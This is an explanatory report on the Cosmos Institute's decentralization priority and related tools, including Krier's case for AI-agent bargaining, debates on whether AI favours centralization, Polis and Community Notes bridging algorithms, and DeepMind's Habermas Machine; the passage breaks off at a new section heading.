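# The Cosmos Institute's decentralization priority: AI, collective deliberation and the concentration of power

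## What the Cosmos Institute means by decentralization and what it has funded

The Cosmos Institute is a US nonprofit that publishes essays, runs fellowships and gives grants for work on artificial intelligence and human flourishing. Its founder is Brendan McCord, an entrepreneur who had sold two companies, and it launched publicly in September 2024. Its three principles are reason (later renamed truth-seeking), decentralization and human autonomy. A typical grant is $1,000 to $10,000, and the recipient has 90 days to build a working prototype. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has funded more than 150 projects, mostly with money from individuals and foundations committed to "the principles of a free society".

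Decentralization is the hardest of the principles to define, because people can spread out one part of an AI system and leave another concentrated. It helps to distinguish judgement (who forms the opinions that go into the system), control (who owns the system and can change it) and decision (who can act on its output). For example, a town might ask ten thousand residents about a new road, have one company's AI model summarise the answers, and give the summary to a mayor who may ignore it. The residents supply the judgement, but the company keeps control and the mayor keeps the decision. If the town switches to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it gains control, but the mayor still decides.

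Much of the present argument is about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as buying, booking or negotiating, with little supervision. A personal agent acts for one person and may deal with other people's agents.

### The founding statement

In its launch announcement, the Cosmos Institute took its idea of decentralization from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who described American democracy after touring the United States in the 1830s. Cosmos reads him as saying that a vibrant society needs "the spontaneous associations of free individuals, not top-down control or isolated existence". It therefore champions "AI that decentralizes power and enables bottom-up solutions", which it says would allow "individuals and communities to co-create a richer, more diverse society".

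Cosmos fears that AI systems, and the rules governing them, will concentrate power and stifle local initiative. It also fears that people will become isolated, retreating into what Jack Clark, a founding fellow of Cosmos and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "hall-of-mirrors culture". A private model on a laptop gives its user full control but does not address this second fear. Tocqueville would still have counted a life spent alone with it as a failure. He admired townships and juries, where people learn to govern themselves by doing it together.

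The phrase "bottom-up solutions" could cover a market, a cooperative or a citizens' assembly. Cosmos doesn't name any tool for collective deliberation, in which a group exchanges reasons and revises its views before deciding. It comes closest under the heading of reason, where it hopes AI will help diverse minds collaborate. Its current one-line definition of decentralization, "systems that resist coercion, capture, and control", is narrower and omits the associations. A payment network that nobody can shut down would meet this definition even if it did nothing to bring neighbours together.

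Resisting control also doesn't require everyone to own the technology. In a Cosmos passage that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the writer accepts that a handful of companies hold the strongest models and that community-run alternatives "will never match their capabilities". The proposed remedy would leave those companies in control of the models but put a thick layer of institutions between them and the public, so that the companies have to satisfy many different parties.

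### The economic argument

The institute's name is itself a piece of this theory. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* contrasts *taxis*, an order that somebody designs, with *cosmos*, an order that emerges from people's separate actions, as in markets and science. A detailed account of how AI might extend such an order comes from Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a guest essay for Cosmos. He leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. His argument runs roughly like this:

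1. People constantly impose costs on one another that no price reflects. Economists call these externalities.
2. A central authority cannot write good rules for them, because the knowledge it would need is local, momentary and often unspoken. This is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point.
3. The people involved could settle many such conflicts themselves if bargaining were cheap. This is Ronald Coase's.
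4. Bargaining has not been cheap. Transaction costs (the cost of finding the people affected, bargaining with them and enforcing the deal) have been so high that societies fell back on central rules.
5. AI agents can cut those costs to a small fraction of what they are now.

If all five hold, agreement could replace many of the rules governments now impose. Krier also draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities running fisheries and forests by their own local rules, so the idea does not depend on AI alone.

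His main example is a delivery truck on a street where a family has a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for emitting diesel fumes there, and the neighbours' agents do the same. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour, then either pays the "clean air fee" or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest way to the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero, or even pay to clear a path. Automated escrow holds the money, so nobody has to go to court over small sums.

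Suppose, for illustration, that forty households each ask for 10 cents to let a truck through, or $4 in all. A driver whose detour would cost $3 takes the detour, while one whose detour would cost $6 pays the $4 and drives through. The households then receive what they asked for in return for putting up with the fumes. A ban would have kept both trucks out and an open road would have let both in, but the bargain admits only the truck whose detour would cost more than $4. No official needs to know anything about asthma or delivery schedules for this to work.

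The decision here is spread about as widely as it can be. Judgement is more mixed, because the family has the preference but the agent puts a number on it, using a model of the family built up over many conversations. Whoever provides the agent controls it. Krier relies on competition to keep providers loyal to users, in a market where switching costs approach zero. That forecast may be optimistic, since an agent becomes more valuable as it learns about its user, which makes switching harder.

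### Where the bargain runs out

The truck example assumed that the households own the air. Suppose instead that the truck has a right to pass, so the households must pay it to go round. Clean air is worth $4 to them and the detour costs $3, so they can still strike a deal, and the truck takes the same route as before. But if the households are poor and can spare only 5 cents each, or $2 in total, the truck comes through, even though the child's asthma is just as bad.

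Krier recognizes that who starts with which right is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and that this choice tends to stick because people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He would start from the rights that centuries of case law have settled and leave changes to democratic politics. The scheme therefore depends on the institutions it was meant to relieve. Krier himself describes democratic politics as ossified, slow and captured, though he expects agents to improve it.

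To address inequality, he proposes vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power, so that everyone has a competent agent, much as public defenders give everyone a lawyer. Agents could also instantly unite ten thousand residents against a factory. These measures would do much more about unequal agents than about unequal wealth. In his own example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now, and a better agent would only make the sale go more smoothly. He also argues that some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, should go to an equal vote instead of the highest bidder. Someone must then decide, by some means other than bidding, which questions go to a vote.

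Krier's proposal for dealing with holdouts has a smaller problem. Where a developer needs the consent of every homeowner, each owner would privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single offer at a common price. The owner with the highest figure can gain by padding it, although Krier says padding gains an owner nothing, which is true for most of them. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, the highest figure sets that price, so its owner benefits from raising it as long as the developer still buys. Krier also proposes a tax on whatever value an owner declares, which would make bluffing expensive.

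A reader objected in the comments that some friction is useful. Writing a job application used to take effort, and employers could learn something about applicants from that effort. Now that AI can produce custom applications by the hundred, matching people to jobs has become harder. Claims of asthma might also become less informative once they take no effort to make and bring in a fee.

A harder problem, which Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that rulers cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain, since no court stands above them to enforce it. Krier proposes public records of every deal and automated auditing of government. These would make it easier to see when a ruler breaks a bargain, but would not provide anyone who could enforce it.

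He also concedes that the system can do little about someone who intends to release a pathogen, because such a person "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He leaves preventing that to the state, along with running the courts that make companies pay their clean air fees. He wants a leaner state than today's, but one that still sets absolute limits on what agents may do. The essay therefore still relies on a central authority to prevent catastrophe, which is some people's main worry about AI.

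### Whether AI favours the centre

This assumes that Hayek's point still holds. Erik Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens it in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. They consider a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain, and ask who should own its assets to give everyone the best incentive to put in effort.

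The outcome in their model depends mainly on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters runs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could realise without headquarters. The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each one its average contribution across all the orders in which they might have joined. Leaving out the terms common to both arrangements, a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker under central ownership, so central ownership produces more whenever that condition holds. With α at 0.2, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent to meet the condition.

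Hayek's argument is represented as a restriction that what a manager knows about the neighbourhood cannot be passed on to anyone else. Under that restriction, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café without the manager, so local ownership is always better. AI removes the restriction by turning such knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, and who now has less information than Walmart's analysts have in their sales records.

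AI also lets headquarters attend to more sites at once. If headquarters can process only K of its N sites, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With a hundred sites and α again at 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 12 when headquarters can follow ten sites, but only by about 1.2 when it can follow all hundred.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Between 1977 and 2007 the share of US retail sales and employment in single-location shops fell from about half to a third. This evidence supports the direction of their claim more than its size. They also list forces that work against centralization, including rare situations with little data, communication delays and laws that require a human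 to decide. Know-how can also spread outwards from headquarters, they note, which is roughly what happens when a small firm downloads a capable open-weight model. They still expect significantly more centralization overall.

The Cosmos Institute replied to them by name in *AI won't fix central planning*. The essay begins with tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A bank manager senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She could not list the cues, and any dataset built to imitate her would contain only what somebody had already thought worth recording. She also has her own reputation at stake. The essay then discusses knowledge that does not exist until someone takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Because scrapping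 the price system would be irreversible, the Cosmos Institute puts the burden of proof on those who think a planner could do better.

The argument from tacit knowledge is the shakier of the two. The essay itself notes that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea famous, thought schooling in theory could never replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. The argument is also in tension with the other essay Cosmos published, in which Krier counts on agents to turn tacit desires into "machine-readable prices". If no system can capture what the bank manager senses, it is hard to see how a personal agent could capture how much its owner values a quiet street. If agents can do this, they will produce the records that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say make central coordination feasible. Krier would keep those records private with cryptography, and a lot would then depend on who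 controls the agents.

The Walkman argument is stronger, because nobody could have recorded a demand that the product itself created. But it only rules out a planner for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict only larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less say, all of which can happen while market prices remain. Morita himself was at the top of a large company and overruled everyone below him. A reader of the Cosmos essay similarly argued that even if perfect planning is impossible, a state with sensors, machine vision and language models could plan far more than states do today, and do harm by it.

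### McCord's own reason

McCord's case for decentralization rests on moral grounds and does not depend on efficiency. A Cosmos Institute subscriber asked whether the institute's principles were just "a well-packaged preference", given that China's AI strategy is also coherent and philosophical but starts from different premises. McCord agreed that the principles are substantive commitments, but called them conditions for having any moral commitments at all. He argues that a moral doctrine has a legitimate hold on people only if they can genuinely endorse it, which takes autonomy. A doctrine worth endorsing must also be open to refutation, which requires truth-seeking. And if no person or committee is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone, a few actors should not build their own view of human nature into the systems everybody uses. Decentralization leaves people room "to try things,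 get them wrong, and leave". He also expects a system that gives up self-correction, as he believes China's does, to prove brittle, though he calls this a bet rather than a proof.

The last step is weaker than the earlier ones, because human fallibility is a good reason to want exits and ways of correcting mistakes but a weaker guide to how many owners there should be. People might have those safeguards with a single provider they can really leave, and might lack them with ten providers whose models are nearly identical. McCord also grants that evidence of worse outcomes in some domain would count against decentralization there, so he holds it more conditionally than autonomy, which he treats as the basis for everything else. He says the institutions that would serve as Tocqueville's townships when the medium is computing power "don't exist yet".

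### What the grants went to

The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing Cosmos Grants* named reason, decentralization and human autonomy as the grants' themes. The first recipients included William Morgan, who was designing a "Market Turing Test" to measure AI against the market, and Erik Bordeleau, who was building a decentralized commons for the live arts. Decentralization is a clearer theme among the 25 grantees in *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants*. The philosopher Seth Lazar received support for technical and regulatory groundwork for an open agent economy, meant to counter the power of the platform companies building the first capable agents. Keir Reid was funded to develop a way to measure the risk that AI concentrates power, and Joel Christoph to design economic models for decentralized AI governance.

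By 2026 the Cosmos Institute no longer used decentralization as a category for selecting projects. Its call for applications, *Cosmos Grants are back!*, still includes decentralization in the mission but offers only two tracks, human autonomy and truth-seeking. Cosmos runs the truth-seeking track with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. The institute then announced its largest cohort yet, 80 projects: 40 under autonomy, 33 under truth-seeking and 7 from a philosophy seminar at Oxford.

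A few of the 80 projects fit the decentralization priority, though they were submitted under other headings and competed on other criteria. Branton DeMoss and Simon Bührer are compressing neural networks so that AI can run on personal hardware. Gene Kogan is prototyping AI that a community owns, and Kaivalya Rawal is measuring how the training that shapes a model's behaviour can shift control from users to platforms. Others are prototypes for deliberation, including one in which AI delegates negotiate how to spend a real fund.

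However, one listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, *AI Project Grants, General Application*, mentions "specific streams for truth-seeking, human autonomy, and decentralization". The listing is undated and has a notice that AI generated the text. It may describe an earlier round, because it gives a decision time of about three weeks and the 2026 call gives about four. Cosmos once funded a general track, alongside the second cohort in the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. In late November 2026, the Cosmos Institute's grants page, *Cosmos Grants*, showed no round after the one that closed on 26 July, and its headline mentioned only autonomy and truth-seeking.

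Decentralization has a firmer place in the institute's research. In 2026 the Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* announced a group to study all three principles, with eight new senior fellows. They include Krier, Lazar and Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist whose lab tests how language models respond to authoritarian requests. The institute's *Research & Fellowships* describes the third research area as how "institutional and social arrangements facilitate self-governance". This is closer to Tocqueville than the one-line definition is. Five of the eight new fellows work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Lazar's grant was meant to counter the centralizing power of companies like these.

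## Finding agreement between opposed groups: Polis and Community Notes

Krier's agents would settle disputes by finding a price. Polis, an open-source tool for consulting the public, and Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to posts on X, rely on votes instead. Both use bridging, which ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree rather than by their total support. A group of 400 can always outvote a group of 100 under majority rule, but with bridging either group can keep a statement from ranking highly.

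Neither system is deliberation in the full sense, because users don't argue with one another. Polis doesn't let users reply to each other, and people who rate notes on X mostly do so alone, which is very different from taking part in Tocqueville's associations. The software mostly finds agreement that already existed, though perhaps nobody knew about it.

### How Polis works

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which runs as follows:

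1. An organiser writes a prompt and usually adds a few opening statements.
2. Participants see short statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of their own.
3. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
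4. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most, reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
5. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using whichever number separates them most cleanly.
6. For each statement, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2). It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get a consensus score.

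The extra 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. Suppose group A has 400 members, group B has 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 380 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 78% | 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.10 |
| Y | 260 of 400 | 65 of 100 | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores much higher on consensus. Because the formula multiplies across groups, enthusiasm in one group can't make up for rejection in another, and a group's size makes almost no difference.

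This protects minorities, but it could also reward a small organised bloc. Suppose twenty more people join, all voting for X and against Y, and their other votes are unusual enough for the software to treat them as a third group. Y's score falls to about 0.02 while X stays near 0.10, so twenty people out of 520 have reversed the ranking. Identity checks can stop one person from posing as twenty, but twenty real people could still coordinate their votes.

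The software also picks which statement each person sees next. It favours statements that are new, have drawn agreement or help to place people on the map, so a good statement submitted late has some chance of being noticed. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements still collect more votes.

### Uber in Taiwan and a plan for Bowling Green

The best-documented use of Polis is a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a process that civic technologists ran with the Taiwanese government. Facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

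The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. The groups also disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The vTaiwan process then moved to face-to-face talks and eventually to legislation. Small and colleagues, most of whom work for the organisations behind Polis, argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these points of agreement. That is plausible, since the participants wrote the statements themselves, but nobody ran such a poll for comparison.

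A larger consultation took place in early 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where the county used Polis to collect ideas for a 25-year plan. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise thousands of statements. The residents' votes still determined which statements had broad support. But few officials will read thousands of statements, so the model that writes the summary greatly influences what they learn. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reported that limits on how much text a model could process at once significantly affected the quality of its results. Those limits have since eased, but a model that can read every statement may still leave out a minority's point.

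### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the scoring method, and X still uses the same kind of model. It predicts each rating as

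predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the average across all ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater tends to be, and i<sub>n</sub> is the note's own term. The last part multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. The software infers viewpoints from who has rated which notes helpful, without asking anyone to declare one, and on X they correspond closely to the political left-right divide. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note only if its own term reached 0.40.

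Suppose the average is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Ninety left-leaning raters mark a note helpful (1) and ten right-leaning raters mark it unhelpful (0). Birdwatch's earliest rule, which required 84 per cent support, would have displayed this note. But the model can reproduce all hundred ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of −0.5 and an own term of zero, since 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, so the note stays hidden. If both sides had rated it helpful, its viewpoint could not have explained the ratings. Its own term would have risen to about 0.5, and X would have displayed it.

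If only a note's admirers rated it, viewpoint and the note's own term would explain the ratings equally well. To limit how much one-sided support raises the note's own term, Wojcik and colleagues penalise large values, with a penalty five times heavier on that term than on viewpoint. In the example, the fit with the lowest penalty attributes about 0.42 to viewpoint and only 0.08 to the note itself.

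The 2022 method then repeated the calculation without raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a check on the notes that contributors had written, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. It is a sensible way to exclude careless or hostile raters, but it also excludes some people who sincerely disagree with the rest.

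### The effect of a note, and how late it comes

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes on random samples of its users. In April 2022, people who saw a misleading tweet with a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with its claim than people who saw the tweet alone. In a separate experiment on the live site, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts. Later studies that tracked posts rather than individual users found larger effects. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one that found a 46 per cent drop in reposts once a note was in place and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62 per cent. Some of the difference may come from what each study measured, because when one person decides not to repost, that person's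 followers are also less likely to see the post and repost it.

These effects begin only when the note appears. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median wait of 18.1 hours, while posts on average collect half of their reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving at that rate, about 87 per cent would have happened by the time the note arrived. Cutting the remainder by 46 per cent would reduce the total by only about 6 per cent. This estimate is rough because some posts circulate for days, but it shows how much the delay could reduce the benefit. Much of the delay comes before there is a note to rate. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median note that reached helpful status did so 6.2 hours after it was written, while the median post waited 15.3 hours for its first helpful note.

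*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that displaying a Community Note on a post increases moral outrage in the replies by 16 per cent and anger by 13 per cent.

### AI note writers

X has responded to the delay by letting AI write notes. Since September 2025, anyone who passes some quality checks has been able to connect an AI writer, though human contributors still rate the notes. X's own AI writer is by far the most prolific. According to Miller and colleagues, who are on the team that runs Community Notes, it wrote 41 per cent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those displayed. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent in roughly a year, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on X may account for part of the increase.

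Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. But some may have stopped bothering to write notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a more careful comparison from outside the company. Over three months, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

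They also report that AI notes did better with raters across the political spectrum, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

X's writer does more than Li and Bakker's to predict how raters will respond. X trained one of its models on what contributors had previously found helpful, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. If a published note does badly, the system can delete it after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of time, since the writer produces 52 per cent of displayed notes while using 22 per cent of the ratings. But such filters would tend to reject true notes on divisive subjects before any human could rate them.

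A newer Community Notes feature is closer to deliberation, at least between people and a machine. Since February 2026, X's model Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). The Habermas Machine similarly uses an AI to draft a statement for a whole group.

### True notes that stay hidden

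Most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 per cent of about 30,000 notes on health posts never collected enough votes for a verdict. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6 per cent of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. The top-rated notes were on topics such as whether French has a word for "toes", and only about 13 per cent of all the notes concerned the election.

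A low rate is not in itself a failure, because many notes are wrong, unnecessary or attached to posts that few people see. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for display. The other 46 per cent had enough ratings but still did not reach agreement. Notes can also lose agreement after they are displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes about politics and health were more likely than others to do so.

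Wojcik and colleagues foresaw the problem. They wrote that in an extreme case the system might pick out good notes only on trivial topics, but that in practice it had also produced good ones on contentious political and health topics. They deliberately chose to miss good notes rather than display bad ones. That choice seems to have worked, since a study that Miller and colleagues cite judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. A displayed note is therefore probably right, but readers can infer very little about whether a post is true from the absence of a note.

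Polis can produce bland agreement in a different way. One of the most popular statements in the Uber consultation held that the government should meet the challenge of Uber and improve taxis, so that everyone could enjoy the same quality of service. Few people would oppose this, and it gives little guidance on what to do. Requiring liability insurance was more specific. *Opinion Groups*, by The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, points out that the tool also shows participants where people who think differently stand, so an organiser who reports only the points of consensus leaves out that part of the result.

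### Organised and self-selected raters

Bridging makes it hard for one side to get a note displayed on its own, but easy to block one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and it lost that status within about a day. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals. Almost a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the scoring formula makes this result likely if enough subscribers with the same political leaning responded.

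Meta (2025), which has its own version of Community Notes, replies that users can't easily game a system that requires agreement across viewpoints. Meta also requires a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and admits contributors at random from a waiting list. The agreement requirement stops an organised group from approving a note by itself, but makes it easier for the group to block one. Random admission is a better defence, because an organiser can't choose which followers get in.

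Even without a campaign, participants choose themselves. Bridging corrects for one side turning up in greater numbers, but not for the absence of people who don't take part. A random sample would represent the public better. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* argues that deliberation in a well-drawn sample is likely to be more representative than a low-turnout election. It also takes seriously the objection that people outside the sample may no longer feel represented if its members change their minds. To address self-selection, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed ordinary Twitter users, 64 per cent of whom found the selected notes helpful. The figure was nearly 80 per cent among Democrats but only about half among Republicans, so the notes had less cross-party appeal among the public than among the raters.

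### Who picks the topic, runs the scoring and acts on the result

Both systems rely on the judgement of many people, but in Polis the organiser chooses the prompt and can remove statements. Moderators in the Uber consultation removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and Small and colleagues admit that the platform depends on "benevolent moderators". Contributors to Community Notes have more say over the agenda because they can write notes on any post on X.

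Control is easier to transfer in Polis than in Community Notes, because a town that distrusts the organiser can run its own copy of the software. X also publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can check whether the ratings justify a note's status. X says its staff cannot edit notes, but only X can change the threshold for that status or decide who may contribute.

Publishing the code has let others use it, including Meta, which built its version on X's algorithm after announcing in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States. Another large company therefore controls a notes system. Meta has excluded advertisements from it and can remove notes that break its rules. Meta also asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content policies, what countries to leave out when expanding notes abroad. It was unsure how the scoring would work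 in countries where people divide along ethnic lines more than political ones. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned of particular risks under repressive governments and during elections and conflicts.

Arora and colleagues have shown a way to remove the notes from the company's control entirely. Their prototype attaches notes from X to posts making the same claim on Bluesky, a rival network. Of 340 claims they studied, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching posts were published after the note was available. However, about 27 per cent of the system's matches in testing were wrong, and Bluesky's users would be relying on the judgement of raters on a different network.

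The two systems differ most in how their results lead to decisions. When a note passes the threshold, X displays it without needing an official's approval, but the post stays up. On Meta's platforms, a post with a note doesn't lose reach either. A Polis consultation can help shape a national law, but the government is free to ignore it. Small and colleagues quote an earlier assessment that the main difficulty is "making the case for opinions generated here to become policy and legislation".

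## AI that mediates or speaks for people: the Habermas Machine and personal agents

Polis and Community Notes mostly sort statements that people wrote. An AI mediator drafts a statement for the whole group from its members' views, but the members still write their own opinions and judge the draft. A personal agent can write the opinions and judge the draft for its owner, who may not know that a discussion took place.

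### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people who never spoke to one another. A round took about 15 minutes:

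1. Each member writes a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to find the leading candidates. It compares candidates in pairs, and near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
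5. The members rank the leading candidates themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank those, and they then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

The third and fourth steps amount to a simulated election, which lets the system try out dozens of drafts without asking anyone to read them all. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the system's success in winning endorsement to this part. They also warn that if the second model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, those people have less influence over which drafts the group sees. One remedy they suggest is to show members the predictions and let them correct any errors.

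The voting rule protects a minority less than bridging does. If three members slightly prefer statement A and two strongly prefer statement B, A wins by three to two. The minority's main chance to influence the statement comes in the critiques. Minority members made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

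### The 2024 results

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator, with some training and a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found them clearer, though no better at including the minority's view. The machine's advantage was modest, and because the human mediators were amateurs, the result is little evidence of how it would compare with professionals.

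Opinions within groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five groups.

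In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediator, and agreement didn't change. But agreement seemed to rise in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore have come from having a shared draft to react to, whoever wrote it.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups had followed the slant of the machine's statements and found no significant link, but the estimate leaned in that direction, so a small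 influence remains possible.

All of these results come from the team that built the system, and no one else seems to have replicated them yet. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a model already dated in 2024, so a mediator built on current models might perform quite differently.

### Objections to aiming for agreement

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) covers critiques of consensus as a goal, including Volpe's argument that optimising for it may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. The 2024 paper's answer is that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement instead. That is probably right, but then whoever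 controls the prompt decides whether a group hears mainly about its agreements or its disagreements.

The objection becomes more serious as groups grow, because a statement that a thousand people can accept may say very little. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time until one remained. Residents could check the statements at each layer, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But if 100 residents shared an unusual concern and one of them sat at each table, the machine might leave it out of every table's statement as one person's view, even though a tenth of the residents held it.

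The machine also keeps people apart. This spares them social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust, which Tocqueville would have thought a large omission. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, without trust, a policy people support in principle may fail in practice.

### Habermolt: deliberating through representatives

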